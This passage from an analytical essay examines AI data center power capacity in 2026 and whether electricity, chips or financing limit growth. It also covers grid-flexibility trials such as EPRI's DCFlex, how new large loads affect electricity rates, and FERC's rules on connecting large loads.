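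### The largest sites in late 2026

Developers seldom disclose enough to calculate a training run's power use, so the best check on the projection is the power capacity of the sites. As of November 2026, the largest is the campus Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2, the successor to the Memphis cluster, has 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW. These estimates cover only the computers. Epoch usually adds 20% for cooling and other overheads at an Amazon site, which brings New Carlisle's maximum draw to about 1.2 GW.

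The trend line in *Scaling Intelligence* reaches 0.4 to 0.7 GW at the start of 2027. A run that used between a third and a half of New Carlisle would match it. Nobody outside the companies knows whether any run has used that much of the site, since a site this size can handle many jobs at once.

Growth rates are a better test. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. This is growth by a factor of about 2.3 a year, near the bottom of the projected range. Epoch AI calculated that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an efficiency gain of about 43% a year, in the middle of the 33% to 52% that the analysts assumed. If training runs also lengthen by 10% to 20% a year and use a constant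 share of the largest site's computing capacity, training compute grows by a factor of 3.6 to 3.9 a year, somewhat less than the central assumption of 4.2.

The projection for 2028 also looks reachable. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should have 2,263 MW for its computers by the second quarter of that year, enough for a training run of 1 to 2 GW. No site that Epoch tracks could host a run of more than 4 GW. That is weak evidence against the 2030 figure, because Epoch lists a planned site only after construction starts, and developers can turn empty land into a working data center in under two years. The boldest forecast looks less likely to come true. Anthropic predicted in March 2025 that frontier runs would need networked clusters of 5 GW by 2027, but the three largest sites in the world, which serve rival companies, now add up to 2.8 GW.

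National capacity, however, has grown faster than the analysts expected. They assumed AI data centers worldwide had about 10 GW of capacity in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the figure at about 30 GW by the last quarter of that year. Growth of 70% from 10 GW would have reached only 17 GW, so their starting estimate was probably too low. If half of the 30 GW is in the United States, American capacity needs to grow only about 35% a year to pass 50 GW at the start of 2030.

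### Power, chips or money

The view that electricity is the main limit on AI's growth had wide support in 2025. In *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called it the most binding constraint on US computing capacity. Its central measure was "speed-to-power", the time a data center waits for its electricity, which Mansoor also emphasizes. By December 2025, however, Epoch's researchers were arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

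Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, expects chips rather than electricity to limit AI's growth. According to a second-hand summary, *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, Patel expects shortages of processors and especially of high-bandwidth memory, and says that "scaling power in the US will not be a problem". Patel also co-wrote *US Grid Constraints*, which describes a grid that can't keep up with demand. The two positions are compatible if companies can generate their own power, and Patel's estimate of 20 GW of new US supply a year includes gas plants as well as grid upgrades.

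Others think financing will limit AI's growth before electricity does. The Information drew that conclusion from a panel of executives at Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, and cited an estimate by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion. All three companies rent out AI chips and have to raise large sums to buy them, so capital would naturally be a major concern for them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, based on Anthropic's expansion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's chips and lent another $15.2 billion for five data centers, under a program that Anthropic had announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Broadcom or Google backed most of the debt, and both profit when Anthropic uses more of these chips. Lenders wanted 8.5% interest on the riskiest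 part of the chip debt, which had no such backing, and 5.75% on the largest backed part.

The same deals help explain why expensive electricity hasn't stopped companies from building data centers. The chips and buildings together cost roughly $45 billion per gigawatt. Using a gigawatt all year takes 8.76 TWh, which costs about $700 million at an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour, or $3.5 billion over the five years of Anthropic's chip lease. Doubling the price of power would add less than a tenth to the total. A year's delay would leave $45 billion of equipment idle or force the company to buy it later, so paying extra for on-site turbines makes sense.

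Computing capacity is scarce. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand and that customers were running into usage limits and outages. But a lack of electricity may not be the cause. AI companies often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have, and they may have bought too little.

The grid seems to be the tightest limit for developers that want a full connection as soon as their buildings are ready. For the few companies that can pay for their own generation, chips are probably the tighter limit, though the evidence for this is weaker. Money has not been the limit so far, but it could become one before 2030. Epoch calculated in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Further growth in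 spending would then depend on borrowing or reserves.

A shortage of grid capacity will mostly make data centers wait for power rather than cause blackouts. The grid consultant Rob Gramlich told Fortune (2026) that utilities generally don't connect customers they can't serve reliably. Gramlich expects some data centers to wait years for full service, and others to accept connections that the utility can interrupt when the grid is strained.

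## Flexible data centers, reliability and who pays

Mansoor has argued for interruptible connections since at least March 2024. At CERAWeek that month, EPRI was considering deals in which data centers would shut off when demand peaked, so that utilities could build less generating capacity. He told The Hill that utilities should use the "smartness" in the grid rather than meet growth "in a brute force way".

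### The case for flexibility

In a typical grid, 10% to 20% of generating capacity serves demand during only 1% of the year, according to the same article. Mansoor reasons that if data centers cut their use in those hours, utilities can connect them sooner and build fewer plants for them. The energy given up looks small, as it did for the 400 MW site described earlier. One percent of a year is about 88 hours, and a 1 GW site that cuts its power by 25% for that long gives up 22,000 MWh, about 0.25% of what it would use at full power all year.

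The claim about idle capacity is sound. EPRI's *Win-Win Watts* (2026), a white paper on electricity prices, puts average US demand at about 55% of the peak. But a 25% cut doesn't necessarily make room for the whole site. If the grid has no spare capacity at its peak, the site would still need 750 MW of new capacity after the cut. To connect without new power plants, it would have to stop drawing from the grid in the hour of highest demand, although it could cut less when demand is lower.

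A Duke University study that regulators often cite shows the same thing for PJM, which runs the country's largest regional grid, from New Jersey to Illinois. According to Argus Media's *Regulators press data centers to cut load, or wait* (2026), PJM could absorb 18 GW of new load if customers cut "half a percentage point for roughly two days". The figure makes sense if the new customers give up half a percent of their annual energy, which is equivalent to switching off completely for 44 hours. It can't mean cutting their power use by half a percent for two days, since that would free only 90 MW.

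*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) cites research of this kind for the claim that the grid could make room for 100 GW of data centers nationally if they cut their power use by about 25% for up to 200 hours a year. With a uniform 25% cut, those data centers would still draw 75 GW at the peak, so the claim holds only if the grid already has room for that much or if the cuts are far deeper in the worst hours.

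Mansoor has become more confident in flexibility since 2024. That year he called it increasingly indispensable and said small reactors and hydrogen could not be deployed quickly enough, according to S&P Global's *Listen* (2024). By March 2026 he expected large-load flexibility to be "the biggest thing to happen on the grid in the next five years", according to Semafor's *Data centers’ new strategy to reduce power crunch* (2026). He also said that technology companies' plans to build their own power plants would always be insufficient. SemiAnalysis, by contrast, expects on-site generation to serve most new data centers by 2028. Mansoor still presents flexibility as a complement to construction. Riley (2026), *EPRI launches new framework to classify flexibility for large electric loads*, quotes him calling it the "third leg of the speed-to-power stool", beside generation and transmission.

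### How a data center cuts its load

An operator can cap each chip's power, which slows the chip down, or give a job fewer chips. It can also pause a training job after saving a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state, and resume later. For inference, it can send some users' requests to a data center in another region.

Batteries and backup generators instead replace grid power, so a busy site can cut its grid demand to zero while its chips keep running. Grid batteries typically run for two to four hours on a charge. Generators can run for longer, but most burn fossil fuels, and US environmental permits generally limit them to emergencies. EPRI has tested hydrotreated vegetable oil as a cleaner generator fuel at a site in Dallas.

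Utilities and developers have struggled to agree on what a site should offer. Irene Danti Lopez, who leads this work at EPRI, described the problem in EPRI Journal's *How a Common Language for Flexibility Can Speed Large Load Interconnection* (2026). The utility asks what flexibility the data center can provide, the data center asks what the utility needs, and the conversation goes in circles. DCFlex, which now has more than 65 members, published Flex MOSAIC in March 2026 to break the circle. The framework sorts large loads into five classes, which EPRI's *Flexible Data Center Design* (2026) sets out:

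| Class | Notice | Length of each cut | Use per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, critical peaking | Day ahead | Under 5 hours | About 1% |
| B, peaking | Day ahead | Under 5 hours | 5% or more |
| C, prolonged | Day ahead | 24 hours or more | Under 10% |
| D, fast | Over 5 minutes | Under 2 hours | Over 8% |
| E, fully grid responsive | Over 5 minutes | 24 hours or more | Over 30% |

Classes C and D also include the duties of A and B. Mansoor's 1% of the year corresponds to Class A, the least demanding class. If the last column shows a share of hours, a Class E site would have to respond for more than 2,600 hours a year.

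A label alone won't speed up a connection, because planners normally assume that a large customer draws full power in the worst conditions. They can relax that assumption only if someone verifies what the site can do and the grid operator can call on it. Developers also need to know the requirements early, because a battery takes land and permits. EPRI planned to publish the final framework by October 2026. It has also begun case studies, including in California and Illinois, to estimate how much load a real grid could add under each class once the model includes transmission limits.

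### The trials

The first DCFlex trial of AI computing took place in May 2025 at an Oracle data center in Phoenix, on a cluster of 256 NVIDIA A100 chips. Software from the startup Emerald AI cut the cluster's power use by 25% for three hours on two days when local demand peaked. Power use ramped down and back up over 15 minutes, without an overshoot afterward that could have created a new peak.

The trial team sorted the computing jobs into four tiers by how much they could slow down over three to six hours: not at all, by 10%, by 25% or by 50%. Colangelo and colleagues report that all 212 jobs, in 33 experiments, stayed within their limits. The limits were generous, though. In one of the four mixes of work, 20 of the 32 servers ran jobs that could lose half their speed, and another six ran jobs that could lose a quarter. A tougher mix had 14 servers on inference that the software could not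 touch, and it still met the target. (*Win-Win Watts* cites this trial for cuts of 10% to 20%, less than the trial's own 25%.)

The London trial, in December 2025, was a harder test of the software. *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), by Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, describes five days of tests on 96 NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra chips drawing 130 kilowatts. EPRI and National Grid, the British network company, sent 22 requests, some without warning. The cluster shed 30% of its load within 40 seconds in one test and 40% in about a minute in another. It also held cuts of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours, while the highest-priority jobs kept 98.8% of their normal performance.

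These results show that the software can control a cluster's power precisely and that low-priority jobs can absorb the cut, but not that a working data center will offer the same flexibility. EPRI's *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)* says the operator took the London cluster out of production for the tests, so no customer's deadline was at stake. A 1 GW campus is about 7,700 times as large as that cluster, and its cooling and electrical systems have to respond along with the chips. The longest cut lasted ten hours, well short of the 24 that Classes C and E require. Most of the scientists who wrote up the Phoenix results work for Emerald AI, which sells the software, and National Grid is an investor in the company, according to S&P Global (2025).

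*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a third test, this one of inference, in which two 60-kilowatt clusters in Virginia and Chicago shared a stream of simulated requests. When the software limited power in Virginia for three hours, some requests moved to Chicago, where demand rose by 3.1 kilowatts. Users in Virginia would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for an answer to start. The result is promising for the fastest-growing kind of AI work, but the shift was small. Both sites are on PJM's grid, so moving work between them can relieve a crowded line in Virginia but does little when PJM as a whole runs short of power.

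The test that matters most is Aurora, a Virginia site where EPRI planned to try nearly 100 MW of flexible load in late 2026.

### What operators will accept

At CERAWeek in 2026, PJM's chief operating officer, Stu Bresler, said that without curtailment, large customers could wait more than a decade for a connection. Kerry Person, a vice president at Amazon's cloud business, replied that the vast majority of the company's sites can't lower their load on demand, because interrupting the work would affect customers. Person said the only practical option for these sites is backup generation, which their permits don't allow. Google's Amanda Peterson Corio said that many options exist but not every site can respond in the same way. Argus Media also quoted EPRI's David Porter, who agreed that ordinary business computing is far less flexible than AI training.

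So regulators may be counting on cuts that much of the industry can't make. The London partners define a "non-firm" connection in Britain as one that gives a customer power sooner, but the customer may have to give up all of it during faults or heavy loading, usually without payment. The software in London cut power use by at most 40%, so a site that accepted such terms would need batteries or generators for the rest, or would have to stop work.

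Idle chips are expensive as well. At the roughly $45 billion per gigawatt implied by Anthropic's recent deals, a 1 GW site costs about $9 billion a year over five years, or $1,000 for each megawatt-hour it could use. No operator would leave equipment idle at that cost to save $80 of electricity per megawatt-hour. Giving up the 22,000 MWh in the example above would leave about $23 million of equipment unused each year. Some utilities pay up to $100 per kilowatt for interruptible load, and if that is an annual rate, 250 MW would earn $25 million, just enough to cover the loss. But connecting a year earlier would be worth hundreds of times as much, which is why Mansoor's bargain offers a faster connection. Because the operator gets that reward at the start while its obligation lasts for years, the utility needs a contract it can enforce.

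Flexibility doesn't remove every risk to reliability. Planned cuts in data centers' electricity use help a strained grid, but sudden cuts can destabilize it, for example when many data centers switch to backup power after the same voltage dip. EPRI's *Thought Leadership*, a list of DCFlex papers, includes a summary of NERC's highest-level alert on large computing loads and a study of whether rapid swings in those loads could damage the shafts of power-plant turbines.

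Mansoor conceded from the start that smart-grid technology would not be enough, so he predicted record renewable construction, more gas and delayed coal closures. He defended slower decarbonization by arguing that blackouts would turn people against renewables. *Win-Win Watts* likewise says that in many places flexible loads "cannot indefinitely substitute for new capacity". Each flexible data center uses some of the grid's spare capacity when demand is low, so the next one has to cut its use for longer. With enough of them, the grid is short of capacity for much of the year and more has to be built.

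### When new load raises rates

Mansoor told Kuykendall (2025), in *CERAWeek*, that more flexibility could stave off higher bills for ordinary customers. Whether bills are at risk depends on what the new load costs to serve. Suppose a utility sells 10 TWh a year and has to recover $1.2 billion, so its average price is 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then adds 2 TWh:

| Case | Added cost | Total cost | Average price |
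|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | None | $1.20 billion | 12.0 cents |
| The grid has spare capacity | $160 million | $1.36 billion | 11.3 cents |
| The grid needs new plants and lines | $320 million | $1.52 billion | 12.7 cents |

In the second row, the data center costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour to serve and helps pay for existing equipment. In the third, it costs 16 cents and raises the average cost. A flexible data center that avoids using power at peak times needs fewer new plants and lines, which brings its cost down from the third row's figure toward the second's.

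The average can also hide who pays. If the utility charges the data center 9 cents to attract it, but serving it costs 16, other customers have to cover the missing $140 million, and their price rises to 13.4 cents. If the data center pays the full 16 cents, the other customers' price stays the same. They may also have to pay more if a developer cancels a project or leaves early, because the utility still has to pay for the plant.

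So far, new load seems to have held rates down more often than it raised them. *Win-Win Watts* cites Wiser and colleagues, who found that from 2019 to 2024 each 10% increase in a state's load was associated with average prices about 0.6 cents lower. The relationship was weaker for households, and it doesn't show that the added load lowered prices, since data centers prefer states with cheap power.

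Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, tried to avoid that problem by using the length of highway each state received in the 1947 federal plan. They reasoned that data centers follow fiber-optic cables, which follow highways, and that a plan that old has little to do with today's electricity prices. They estimated that 10% more data-center capacity lowered residential prices by about 0.4%, and that growth from 2019 to 2024 lowered them by 6% for the average customer.

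I would be wary of the 6%.

Highways also attract warehouses and factories, which would spread a utility's costs in the same way, but the analysis doesn't control for commercial and industrial sales. The link between highway length and data centers is also fairly weak, although the authors used a statistical test designed for weak links. They warn that shortages of turbines and transformers could reverse the effect, and EPRI's brief on the paper adds that the result may not extend to today's much larger AI sites.

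However, E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found small average rate increases in a subset of US counties after their first data center arrived. PJM is the clearest exception to the national pattern. E3 found that load growth there, mainly from data centers, contributed to the change in capacity prices, the payments power plants receive for being available at peak demand.

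Ann Rendahl, president of the national association of state regulators, welcomed Flex MOSAIC but said that any benefits must come "without shifting costs to customers". In March 2026, seven technology companies signed a White House pledge to protect ratepayers. Whether households are protected in practice depends on the contracts and the rules governing them.

### The rules on large loads

States, which set retail rates, approved 29 special tariffs for large loads in 2025, compared with 14 in the previous seven years. *Win-Win Watts* describes Georgia's rules, which allow special terms for new customers above 100 MW, including minimum bills, contracts of up to 15 years and payment for grid equipment as construction proceeds. In Wisconsin, the utility We Energies proposed that customers of 500 MW or more sign for at least ten years and pay off the remaining value of their dedicated plants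 if they leave. The Indiana utility NIPSCO set up a separate company to build 3 GW for Amazon's data centers and expects to return about $1 billion to other customers over 15 years.

These terms greatly reduce the risk to households but don't eliminate it. Power plants and lines can last 30 to 50 years, so a 15-year contract may cover only part of their cost unless the customer pays it off faster. Texas has addressed reliability more directly, with a law that requires large loads to cut their power use in grid emergencies.

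In October 2025, the energy secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, to consider new rules. On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or change how they connect large loads. FERC (2026) suggested defining these as new customers with a peak of 50 MW or more at a single site. The orders cover cost shifting, power plants located beside data centers, and new transmission services for flexible loads, so they could give Mansoor's bargain a standard legal form. They don't bind utilities outside the six regions, including those in much of the Southeast.

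PJM's experience shows how hard it is to write such rules. It proposed to curtail large loads that didn't bring matching new generation, but in October FERC rejected most of the plan, saying that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). Grid operators filed their responses to the June orders on 16 November. PJM now wants to study new loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review, while others focused on flexibility, customers who bring their own capacity, and clearer costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Interested parties have until 15 December to reply, according to RMI, an energy research group.
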